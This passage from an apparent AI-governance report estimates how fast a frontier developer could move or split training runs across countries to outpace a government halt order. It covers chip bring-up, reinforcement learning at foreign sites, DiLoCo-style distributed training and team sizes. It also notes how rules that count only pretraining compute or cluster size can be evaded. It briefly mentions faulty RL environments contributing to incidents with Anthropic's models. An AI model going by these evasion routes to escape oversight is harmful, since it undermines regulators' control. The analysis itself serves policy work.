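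Prospects for training on Huawei's Ascend chips had improved by 2026. By June, a Huawei-led team had post-trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek model on about 1,000 Ascend chips, according to the Shenzhen government (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training generally takes far less computing than pretraining. On September 30, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of its own low-level libraries, including those for matrix multiplication and communication between chips. Shan and Patel (2026, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*) now consider Huawei's software mature. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its V5 model on the newer Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*).

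About two years separate DeepSeek's first serious attempt to train on Huawei's chips from its planned full run, though DeepSeek spent part of that time waiting for better chips. This is close to a worst case for an American developer, because Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium have trained frontier models for years, and few developers would choose Huawei's chips for an urgent move.

*SIGMA* describes a more typical experience, at Microsoft. The team found errors in four basic parts of the software for its new chips, including one in the calculation of gradients. Diagnosing three failures took 4, 11 and 14 days. A software bug caused only the first. The other two came from poor choices in the model's design and settings, but on new hardware the engineers could not easily tell which kind of problem they had. The finished system trained a 200-billion-parameter model for 75 days with one such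 incident. It ran at 21 percent of peak speed, so a run would need nearly twice as many chips as at 40 percent.

Some developers have already done this work, including Anthropic for Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia chips. Switching a half-finished run from one chip family to another would still need careful numerical checks. Moving between the end of pretraining and the start of post-training would be easier, because the developer needs only the finished weights and can restart the optimizer.

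### Whether AI coding agents shorten the work

AI agents can now write and test software for long stretches with little supervision, so they should shorten bring-up, but there is little published evidence of how much. ZenML's *Scaling Model Training Through Recursive Self-Improvement and Agent-Driven Research Automation* describes how Cursor's researchers use agents to launch and monitor training runs from Slack, but gives no figure for the time saved. *SIGMA* gives before-and-after figures for measures such as recovery time and credits AI tools with part of the gain. The team improved its ordinary automation and hardware tests at the same time, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the AI tools.

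How much AI agents can speed this up depends on the kind of work. Agents are well suited to writing kernels, because they can check a new kernel's output against the old one's and time it to see whether it is fast enough. Many agents can work on different kernels at once. They can also read error logs from thousands of machines and test possible causes overnight. However, burn-in still takes days, and somebody has to replace broken chips and cables by hand. If a fault appears only after a week of training, agents also need about a week to reproduce it.

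Agents therefore probably save the most time on a new chip family, where software is the main obstacle. A developer with the best models might be able to cut several months of work to one or two. On familiar chips, agents would more likely save days. A developer ordered to halt training could still use its existing models for this work, unless the order also restricted their internal use.

### Estimates for three kinds of move

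These estimates start when the developer gets access to the chips and allow for some help from coding agents. Only the burn-in times and parts of the other ranges are based on published figures. The column for a new chip family applies to a developer that has never trained on that family.

| Step | Same chips, same provider | Same chips, new operator | New chip family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and security | Up to 1 day | 3 days to 3 weeks | 3 days to 3 weeks |
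| Machine, network and storage tests | Up to 1 day | 3 to 10 days | 3 to 14 days |
| Software images and new code | Up to 1 day | 3 to 10 days | 1 to 9 months |
| Splitting the model, loading and checking | 1 to 2 days | 2 to 7 days | 2 to 8 weeks |
| Reaching normal speed and reliability | 1 to 3 days | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 to 3 months |
| Whole bring-up, with some steps overlapping | 2 to 7 days | 2 to 7 weeks | 2 to 12 months |

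For familiar chips with a new operator, a reasonable central estimate is about a month, somewhat longer than the 20 days in the first section's invented example. A strict security review could add weeks, and an operator that has never hosted a large training run could add more time.

Training starts before bring-up ends. On familiar chips, the first useful training steps might come one to three weeks after the project gets access to the cluster, at reduced speed and with frequent stops. A government that wants to prevent any training abroad, not just a smooth run, should base its timeline on that earlier date.

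## Moving only post-training and reinforcement learning

A developer that has finished pretraining a model can keep improving it for months without pretraining another. The developer could therefore move only post-training, most of which is now reinforcement learning (RL). RL can use smaller and more scattered groups of chips than pretraining, so more foreign sites would be suitable.

Cursor has shown how much post-training can add to an existing model. It built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a 1.04-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own coding test, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, it scored 61.7, compared with 47.3. Some of the gain came from further pretraining on code before RL.

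Two months later Cursor released Composer 2.5, which starts from the same Kimi model. It ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Moonshot had no objection to Cursor using Kimi. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it described the access as part of an "authorized commercial partnership".

A frontier developer would start from its own, stronger model, and may already have the weights at a foreign site that serves its customers.

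### One step of reinforcement learning

RL repeats a cycle hundreds or thousands of times. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup at Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models. In each cycle, copies of the model called generators attempt 256 tasks, 16 times each. A grader scores all 4,096 attempts, for example by running tests on a program the model wrote. The trainer, a separate group of chips that holds the training state, uses the scores to adjust the weights and sends the new weights to the generators.

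To decide which attempts to encourage, the trainer compares each one with the others at the same task:

advantage = score of the attempt − average score at that task

Suppose a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts pass. The average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has −0.25. The trainer makes the successful answers more likely and the failed ones slightly less likely. If all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

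Most of the computing goes into generating attempts. The model writes them one token at a time, many run to tens of thousands of tokens, and the trainer discards those that provide no training signal. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an earlier Prime Intellect project, generators did about 4.5 times as much computing as the trainer. INTELLECT-3 used 44 servers for generation and 16 for training.

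Generators don't have to wait for the latest weights, which makes it practical to place them far from the trainer. Jaghouar and colleagues found that a small model learned equally well when the generators' weights were up to four steps old. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports its best results with an allowed lag of up to eight steps.

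### Why generators can be far apart

Generators work on separate attempts, so they don't need to exchange data with one another as chips in pretraining do. The 16-bit weights of a trillion-parameter model fit in the memory of about 32 H100s, so a site with a few hundred free chips can run several generators.

The attempts are small files. If all 4,096 reached INTELLECT-3's limit of 65,536 tokens, their text would total about 1.1 GB, which a 1-gigabit-per-second link could carry in 9 seconds. Some systems also return records of how the model processed each token, which increases the amount of data to send.

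New weights are the larger network load. A training step for INTELLECT-3 took about 25 minutes, and sending a trillion-parameter model's 2 TB of weights to a site that often would require a link of about 11 gigabits per second.

Developers can also send much less data. RL changes most weights so slightly that their 16-bit values don't change after rounding. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a method that sends only the changed values, and its tests included a live run over the public internet. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports reducing the data by up to about 100 times, which would turn 2 TB into 20 GB, while producing exactly the same weights at the other end.

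Composer 2 is the best evidence that this works commercially. Its training used AI chips in three regions, with generators in both the United States and Europe. Each update was only "a handful of gigabytes", and each site downloaded it from ordinary cloud storage, with no direct connection to the trainer. So by March 2026 a company was already doing part of its RL across the Atlantic.

This means a government would have to consider many more sites. Generating attempts is nearly the same work as answering customers' requests, so a developer could switch chips to RL at the sites where it already serves its models, even if the connections there are too slow for pretraining.

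Some developers still keep everything on a single network, which is simpler to run if they can get one. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a trainer and generators on one fast network, and Prime Intellect used a single cluster for INTELLECT-3 after training INTELLECT-2 on machines around the world.

### What still needs fast links

The trainer's chips have to exchange results constantly, as in pretraining. For a model with 32 billion parameters, each set of corrections to the weights is 128 GB, and four trainers sharing them would move hundreds of gigabytes every round. INTELLECT-3's servers had links of 400 gigabits per second. But the trainer used only 27 percent of the chips in INTELLECT-3 and about 18 percent of the computing in INTELLECT-2. By those proportions, a project with 50,000 chips would need 9,000 to 13,000 in one place and could spread the rest across other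 sites.

The trainer and the generators also need to calculate matching probabilities for the same text. They run different software, so their probabilities differ slightly, which makes the trainer's updates less accurate. Khatri and colleagues found that doing the model's final calculation in 32 bits on both sides raised the highest success rate that training could reach from 52 to 61 percent. A developer that combined different types of chips at several foreign sites would need to check for such mismatches before trusting the results.

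Tasks and graders have to work abroad too. Many coding tasks run in sandboxes, isolated environments on ordinary servers where the model's programs can't do harm. INTELLECT-3's training used more than 4,000 at once for one set of coding tasks, and Composer 2's system managed hundreds of thousands per cluster. Ordinary servers are much easier to rent than AI chips, but the software can be a bottleneck. Prime Intellect found that standard tools took up to 2.5 seconds to pass on each command when thousands of sandboxes were running, so it wrote its own.

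According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has several thousand RL environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents involving its models. A rushed move that broke some of the environments' graders could therefore make a model less safe as well as less capable.

### Three published projects

| | INTELLECT-2 | INTELLECT-3 | ScaleRL, longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
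| Parameters | 32 billion | 106 billion | 8 billion |
| Chips | A central training cluster and volunteers' mixed chips | 512 H200s | Nvidia GB200s |
| Duration | Two weeks | Two months, including other post-training and trial runs | 100,000 chip-hours |
| Result | 78.8 percent on a mathematics contest, up from 76.6 | 90.8 percent on the same contest | Success rate closely followed a forecast made halfway through |

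INTELLECT-2 shows that RL can run over the public internet. Sending the 62 GB of weights to all the volunteers took 14 minutes on average, while training and generation continued. The model improved only slightly, though, and its instruction-following score fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues explain that the starting model had already been through extensive RL, which left less to gain and seemed to make further training less stable. Frontier developers' released models have also had a lot of RL, so a developer might do better to restart from the checkpoint at the end of pretraining or to bring new tasks.

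INTELLECT-3 started from a base model that had not been through RL. On a programming test, it scored 8 percent higher than the base model developer's own post-trained version. The whole project took at most 740,000 chip-hours, about 1 percent of what a 10²⁶ FLOP pretraining run needs.

### RL's share of training

Frontier developers rarely publish how they divide their compute between pretraining and RL, but RL's share has clearly grown fast. DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours of RL for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model released in January 2025. Khatri and colleagues put that at 3.75 percent of the pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. A tenfold increase in DeepSeek's ratio would bring RL to 27 percent of pretraining and RL compute combined.

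The highest published shares come from Cursor. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Composer 1.5 used more compute for RL than its base model used for pretraining. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's own post-training and RL at 85 percent of Composer 2.5's total compute. These shares are probably higher than at the largest developers, because Cursor specializes in coding and builds on base models that took fairly little compute to pretrain.

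Others describe the same trend without giving a share. Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in January that leading developers were "laser focused" on scaling up RL. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) compared the resources that frontier post-training now needs with those that pretraining needed in early 2023. A reasonable guess for the share is a quarter to a half of training compute for a general-purpose frontier model in late 2026.

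### How long RL would take abroad

Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP in all, half of it for RL, and the developer has finished pretraining. RL uses chips less efficiently, because generating text leaves much of their arithmetic capacity idle. Epoch AI assumes 5 to 20 percent of peak speed for RL and 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. Earlier estimates here used 40 percent for pretraining, which is above that range, so the top of the RL range is the fairest comparison. At 20 percent, the RL stage needs

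5 × 10²⁵ / (0.2 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 253 billion chip-seconds ≈ 70 million chip-hours

This takes 293 days on 10,000 H100-equivalents and 59 days on 50,000, which is about the size of CoreWeave's site in Norway. The table shows the same calculation for other RL shares of the same 10²⁶ FLOP.

| RL share | Chip-hours | Days on 10,000 chips | Days on 50,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
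| 5% | 7 million | 29 | 6 | 3,300 |
| 25% | 35 million | 146 | 29 | 16,000 |
| 50% | 70 million | 293 | 59 | 32,500 |
| 85% | 119 million | 497 | 99 | 55,000 |

At 10 percent of peak speed, all these figures double.

When RL was 5 percent of training, a developer could have finished a model abroad on a few thousand chips. At 50 percent, RL needs as much chip time as pretraining a model with the full 10²⁶ FLOP, because it uses half that FLOP at half the efficiency. Moving only post-training therefore saves little computing. The remaining advantage is that only about 6,000 to 9,000 of the 32,500 chips have to be in one place.

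Adding chips also helps less than the table suggests, because each step builds on the one before. INTELLECT-3 discards an attempt if the weights change more than eight times while a generator is working on it. If a task takes two hours, steps shorter than about 15 minutes would therefore waste attempts. At 15 minutes each, the 7,400 steps of ScaleRL's longest run would take 77 days, however many chips were used. A developer with extra chips could collect more attempts per step, which Khatri and colleagues found slows early progress but produces a better final model.

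RL could start abroad sooner than pretraining because it can use sites that already serve the developer's models. The developer would still have to free up chips at those sites, find a well-connected block of them for the trainer, and get its RL environments working. One to four weeks seems plausible for this, with the environments probably taking longest. If the developer used an unfamiliar operator instead, needing a smaller block of chips would shorten the search but not the time needed to get them working.

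### How far one base model can go

A developer that could do only RL would eventually run short of improvements. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours measuring how success rates rise with RL compute, and fitted this curve:

gain so far = largest possible gain / (1 + (*M* / *C*)ᴮ)

*C* is the compute used, *M* is the amount that delivers half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. They found a *B* of about 2 for their best method. With that *B*, twice *M* delivers 80 percent of the possible gain, and four times *M* delivers 94 percent.

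RL can bring a stronger base model to a higher level of performance. In the same study, a much larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth as much RL compute. In a smaller experiment, Cursor found that models that predicted code better before RL also performed better after it.

Cursor's releases show a similar pattern. Digital Applied reports that Composer 1.5 used the same base model as Composer 1 with 20 times as much RL, but scored only 44.2 on Cursor's test, compared with 38.0 for Composer 1. Composer 2, which had a new base model, scored 61.3. Cursor made other changes as well, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to the new base model.

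It is less clear how soon a frontier developer would reach the ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that gains usually flatten only at levels of compute beyond the reach of most projects. Before that, each doubling of compute improves performance by about the same amount, and a curve with this shape fits the data as well as Khatri and colleagues' curve does. Epoch AI also cautions that there is little public data on RL scaling and that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. The ceiling also applies only to a fixed set of tasks, so new environments could raise it.

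A developer with a recent base model could probably make useful progress abroad for several months. Over a year or more, it would fall behind competitors that were still pretraining better base models.

### Orders that count only pretraining

If an order limited only pretraining, a developer could continue RL at home and would have no need to move. Kaplan raised a similar problem in December 2026, after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which is measured before any RL. 凤凰网科技 reports the scores that Kaplan gave for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability:

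| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher (worse) than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. A limit on pretraining compute would have the same weakness, since it also doesn't cover anything done after pretraining. Kaplan adds that such limits would push developers towards more RL, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways.

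A rule that counts all training compute would help, but its wording determines whether it covers RL. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if the "cumulative" compute used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubted whether that language would cover the methods behind newer reasoning models. In the example above, RL takes 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the EU threshold. If generators do 4.5 times as much computing as the trainer, the trainer's part is about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. A rule that counted new training but left out generation would therefore miss the whole RL stage.

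Two proposals from November 2026 are broader. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes restricting compute used to improve AI capabilities in general, and favors counting too much over counting too little. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log each workload's chip-hours, type, model and data. Dean and Larsen think further auditing measures could keep errors around 6 percent even if companies had strong reasons to cheat.

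Logs of this kind would be especially important at foreign sites. A generator and a customer-service model can run on the same chips with the same software, so a government could not tell them apart by counting chips or reading the power meter. It would need records from the developer or from the data center's owner, who may be outside its jurisdiction.

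## Splitting one training run between countries

A developer could also leave a training run where it is and add data centers in other countries. If one government then stopped the chips on its territory, the chips elsewhere could continue the run. However, the sites would have to keep their copies of the model in sync over links much slower than those inside a data center. Researchers have found methods that need a hundredth of the usual traffic or less. But the largest run with published results over ordinary internet links used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 1/200 of the upper limit for most Claude models of 2026.

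### Why ordinary training needs such fast links

The standard way to spread training across several groups of chips is data parallelism. Each group has a full copy of the model and works on different data. At every step, each site calculates its own slopes *g*, which show how the error changes with each weight. Two sites then average them:

*g* = (*g*₁ + *g*₂) / 2

Both sites use this average to update their weights, so their copies stay identical. With more sites, the average covers all of them.

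The average contains one number for every weight. For a model with a trillion parameters, 16-bit numbers add up to 2 TB, and sending them over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes

16 × 10¹² bits / 10¹¹ bits per second = 160 seconds

If the calculations for one step take 10 seconds, the chips train for 10 seconds out of every 170. A run that would otherwise take 90 days would take more than four years.

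The sites can make the exchange practical by rounding each number to 4 bits, which cuts the transfer to 40 seconds, and by exchanging numbers once per 100 steps instead of after every step. The table shows the share of time the chips would spend training.

| | Exchange at every step | Exchange every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit values, 160 seconds | 6% | 86% |
| 4-bit values, 40 seconds | 20% | 96% |

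Exchanging numbers less often helps much more than rounding them. The calculation assumes two equally fast sites, a link that runs at full speed in both directions, and chips that sit idle during each exchange. With eight sites, a common method of averaging sends about 1.75 times as much data per site, so a 40-second exchange would take 70 seconds. Software can avoid much of this delay by sending numbers while training continues. Distance adds little delay, because a signal crosses the Atlantic in a few hundredths of a second.

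A company with enough fiber could also use ordinary training methods across countries. Sending 2 TB in 10 seconds takes 1.6 terabits per second, which is less than 1 percent of the design capacity of Google's Dunant cable. Few developers could rent that much capacity at short notice, but the largest cloud companies own cables.

Over shorter distances, fast links between data centers are becoming normal. Power and cooling limits are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centers (Shilov, 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*). One company now sells access to two sites 83 km apart, joined by 12 strands of dedicated fiber, as a single cluster (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). The UAE plans to disperse its 5 GW campus, but one training run could still use several of the new sites if they are within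 about a hundred kilometers of each other and the builders lay enough fiber.

### How DiLoCo works

Google DeepMind researchers introduced the best-known method for slow links in 2023 and called it DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". It has five steps:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Site *m* takes *H* ordinary training steps on its own data, without contacting the others. These are the inner steps, and they leave the site with new weights, θₘ.
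3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The sites average these movements to get Δ.
5. Every site applies the same outer update, which in its simplest form is θ ← θ − α · Δ, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, and after 100 inner steps it is 0.90 at one site and 0.96 at the other. It has moved by 0.10 and 0.04, an average of 0.07. If α is 1, both sites set the weight to 0.93, the average of their two values. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries part of the movement from earlier merges into the outer update, so a weight that keeps moving in one direction moves further. This works much better than plain averaging.

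A longer interval *H* between merges reduces traffic but lets the copies drift further apart, and the average of two good models may be worse than either. DiLoCo therefore produces a different model than standard training would, and only experiments can show how much quality it loses.

A later version, *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), divides the weights into pieces and merges them in turn while training continues. In the trillion-parameter example, this would replace a 40-second burst at 100 gigabits per second with a steady flow of about 4 gigabits per second. All the sites must still keep pace with one another.

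Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes that requirement. A central program called the syncer collects pieces of the model from whichever sites are ready, gives more influence to sites that have processed more data, and sends back the result. A site that drops out and returns later picks up the current weights and continues training.

### What the experiments found

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reported that in the first tests, eight groups of chips trained models as well as ordinary training does while communicating 1/500 as much. The models had at most 400 million parameters, which was very small even in 2023.

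The follow-up study *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) measured the effect of splitting training more carefully. Going from one site to eight hurt the model about as much as cutting its training compute by a factor of 1.5, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). If each doubling of the number of sites has the same effect, two sites need about 14 percent more compute than one, and four need about 31 percent more. A developer that wanted the quality of a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 90 days would then need about 37,000 H100s at two sites instead of 32,500 at one. This modest increase may be smaller for large models, because DiLoCo's results improve relative to ordinary training as models grow.

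Streaming DiLoCo reached similar quality with models of up to 4 billion parameters. Together with 4-bit rounding, it reduced the bandwidth needed by a factor of about 100.

In 2024, Prime Intellect used the method outside the laboratory to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens. The run used up to 112 H100s in 14 groups connected over the internet. The groups trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes merging their results, so merging took about 16 percent of the time. The resulting model was mediocre. It scored 32.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing would score 25. Meta's Llama 2 7B, a smaller model trained on twice as much text, scored 41.7.

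Covenant-72B, finished in March 2026, did much better. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe training a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, with participants who could join or leave at any time. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) counts more than 70 of them. Each was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. They merged every 30 steps, and in each block of 4,096 weights they sent only the 64 largest changes. A change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so the average was

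64 × 14 / 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per weight

This is about 1/146 of the usual 32 bits. Each participant recorded what it had not sent and added most of it to the next round, so small changes eventually got through.

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it trained | Over the internet | One cluster | One cluster |
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training text | 1.1 trillion tokens | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
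| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |

The scores show that a model of this size can be trained successfully over the internet. Splitting the run may still have hurt performance, since Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Covenant-72B's newer training data may have made up for some of the loss. A direct test would train the same model on the same data twice, once at a single site and once split over the internet.

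Google has split training runs between separate groups of chips, using smaller models. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) compared training on eight separate groups with ordinary data-parallel training. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text tests with the separate groups and 70.1 with ordinary training. On image tests it averaged 58.8 and 58.7, respectively. Results were also close for models of up to 9 billion parameters trained on less data, and for small mixture-of-experts models, which, like many frontier models, use only part of their weights for each token.

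*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. This was more than 20 times faster than ordinary training would have been on those links. It is the closest published case to what a large developer would do, because it used a few big sites under one owner and no volunteers. The run tested training over long distances, but all four regions were in one country, so it didn't test how the law would affect a run split between countries.

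### How far this is from the frontier

A common rule of thumb is that a run's compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. The table shows this estimate for the runs above and for Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that the company Nous Research trained with a different low-traffic method.

| Run | Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Fraction of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 5-billion-parameter comparison | 5 billion | 3 × 10²² | 1/3,300 |
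| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 1/1,700 |
| Consilience, first run | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1/350 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1/210 |

If Vladimir Nesov's guess is right, Claude Fable 5.0 needed about 630 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. The hardware gap is also very wide. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the gigawatt-scale cluster behind Meta's Muse models, while 70 participants with eight chips each would have had 560 chips.

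Larger runs may exist, since BlockEden.xyz reported in April 2026 that the network behind Covenant-72B was planning one with a trillion parameters. Epoch AI found that the compute of internet-distributed runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. It estimated in December 2025 that internet-distributed runs would take five and a half years to catch up.

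But Epoch AI expected the main obstacle for these projects to be gathering enough chips. It thought training at frontier scale over the internet was technically feasible, although many of the methods were untested at that size or in combination. A frontier developer already has the chips, and its sites would be fewer, more reliable and better connected than Covenant-72B's. The 200-fold gap is therefore weak evidence that a frontier developer would fail. The developer would still be the first publicly known to try training this way at this scale, and it might find problems that small runs don't have.

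Ordinary data-parallel training across data centers has come much closer to the frontier. Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra this way in 2023, using several data centers connected by Google's own fast network. Epoch AI groups the model with others trained with roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 40 times the compute used for Covenant-72B.

Epoch AI also thought frontier companies were unlikely to train over the internet, since they can afford more efficient data centers. An order to halt would give them a reason to do it. Google already has other reasons to develop the method, such as using idle chips in distant places and continuing to use older ones, so the software may be ready before anyone needs it to get around an order.

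### Losing a site

If one of several sites stops, a run that uses Decoupled DiLoCo continues at the others. It loses only the work that site had done since its last merge, which is about 17 minutes' worth if the site had run 100 steps of 10 seconds each.

Google tested this by simulating hardware failures across 1.2 million chips, each of which failed about once a year. Training split across eight separate groups of chips used 88 percent of their capacity for useful work. Ordinary training used 58 percent, even with software that let it continue on the remaining chips after a failure. The simulated failures were short, however, and a government closure would last longer.

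The delay from closing one country's sites depends on how many of the run's chips are there. Suppose a run has 60 days left and uses four equal sites, one of them in the United States. If the US government stops that site, the other three need 80 days to finish. If three of the four sites are American and all three are stopped, the last one needs 240 days. The second case is more realistic for an American developer, because most AI computing is in the United States. A developer could shorten those 240 days by adding foreign sites if it could find the chips for them.

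The syncer is another weak point. It runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips, so it would be fairly easy to replace, but until it was replaced the sites could only train separately, and their copies of the model would diverge. Covenant-72B's participants instead downloaded each other's changes from cloud storage and did the averaging themselves, although a central program chose whose changes to use. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) goes further by letting sites merge approximately, without waiting for all of them to agree, which makes training less sensitive to broken connections.

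### How long it takes to add a site

A site can join partway through a run. In one experiment, Google trained a small model on four groups of chips, with up to 12 more joining at intervals. With the most extra capacity, training took 38 percent less time for the same total compute, with no clear loss of quality.

If a training run can be split between countries, a developer could add a foreign site while the run continues at home, and the home site could later stop without interrupting the run. The training would not move on any single date. A developer that already splits its training between countries for ordinary reasons could relocate almost immediately, although the run might then continue much more slowly.

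A developer starting from nothing would save less. Every site still needs a contract, a security review and bring-up, though work at different sites can overlap and training can start at whichever site is ready first. The merging software also needs testing, which might take a few weeks for a team that has used it before and several months for one that hasn't.

Two sites with about 18,500 H100s each could replace one with 32,500, and more foreign data centers are large enough to host the smaller blocks. Splitting would help most with the largest runs, but these would still need a handful of very large data centers. Finishing a run of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at four sites would take about 160,000 H100-equivalents at each site.

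The sites may also have different chips. Google trained across two generations of its TPUs, one about 18 percent slower than the other, and matched the quality of a run in which every group waited for the slowest. The syncer had to wait briefly for groups that were late. Without that wait, the score on image tests fell from about 37 to 26. Both generations run the same software, so this is weak evidence that a developer could mix Google's chips with Nvidia's.

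### Which laws apply to a split run

Splitting a training run between countries leaves each site subject to the law of the country it is in, and the company subject to the law of its home country.

An order that covers only computing on American soil would stop the American sites and leave the foreign sites running. Splitting a run gives an American developer no legal protection from an order that names the company, but the work abroad is already running when the order arrives, so the government has to secure compliance in several places instead of preventing the work from starting.

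Rules based on a model's total training compute, such as the EU's, should still apply when a run is split between countries. Rules based on cluster size are easier to evade, particularly if they don't count linked data centers as one cluster. Robi Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that distributed training weakens any rule that relies on detecting large clusters.

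A split run also sends the model across borders repeatedly. Relocating a run takes one transfer of the training state, which may finish before a government notices, while a split run that merges every 1,000 seconds for 90 days takes nearly 7,800 exchanges. If export controls covered the weights and the updates to them, every exchange after the controls took effect could be a new violation. The cloud and network companies that carry the data might then refuse to continue, even if the government had no power over the chips abroad.

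Every site holds a full and nearly current copy of the model, so each host government could seize one, and a thief would have more places to attack. A developer that caps outgoing data to protect its weights would have to make an exception for the merges. Each host government could also stop the part of the run in its country or demand something for letting it continue. If the United States persuaded one government to close its site, the run would slow down, but to end it, the United States would have to persuade all of them or give the company an order that it obeyed.

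## Moving the researchers and engineers

A training run needs far fewer people than the company running it employs. A few dozen experienced engineers could probably keep a relocated run going through its first weeks, and some of them could work remotely. Moving a whole research program would involve hundreds or thousands of people, many of whom might refuse to go.

### How many people a run needs

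The credits that developers publish with their models give a rough idea of team sizes.

| Model | People credited | Narrower group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | About 280 | About 20 who watched over the training run |
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | More than 500 | A little over 200 who spent at least two-thirds of the project on it |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | About 200 | About 150 in research and engineering |
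| Gemini 2.5 (Google, 2025) | More than 3,000 | None given |

The length of these lists depends on how generously each developer gives credit, as well as on how many people did the work. Google's includes people who contributed to earlier models, products and tools, but none of the lists includes every technician who kept the chips running.

OpenAI's credits for GPT-4 include a category called "training run babysitting", the job a relocated run needs most. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about 5 after allowing for leave. If a run needs four specialists on duty at all times, for example for hardware, data, software and the model's loss, it needs about 20 people.

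Repeating known work takes even fewer people. In a conversation that OpenAI published in April 2025, Sam Altman asked the team behind GPT-4.5 how small a group could retrain GPT-4 from scratch. Alex Paino, one of the GPT-4.5 leads, guessed five to ten people. GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds. A relocated run is closer to retraining GPT-4, because the team has already chosen its design and settings, but the cluster may be new to everyone.

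The estimates below are judgments based on these figures.

| What the developer wants to do | People needed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a run at a site it already uses | 10 to 20 | First day |
| Bring up a new operator's cluster and restart there | 30 to 80 | First weeks |
| Add post-training and safety tests | 50 to 150 | Within about three months |
| Continue the whole research program | 500 to 2,000 | Within about a year |

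### Skill that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is what people know but have not written down, often because they don't notice they are using it. In AI training, it includes knowing which odd movements in the loss are harmless and which experiments failed two years ago.

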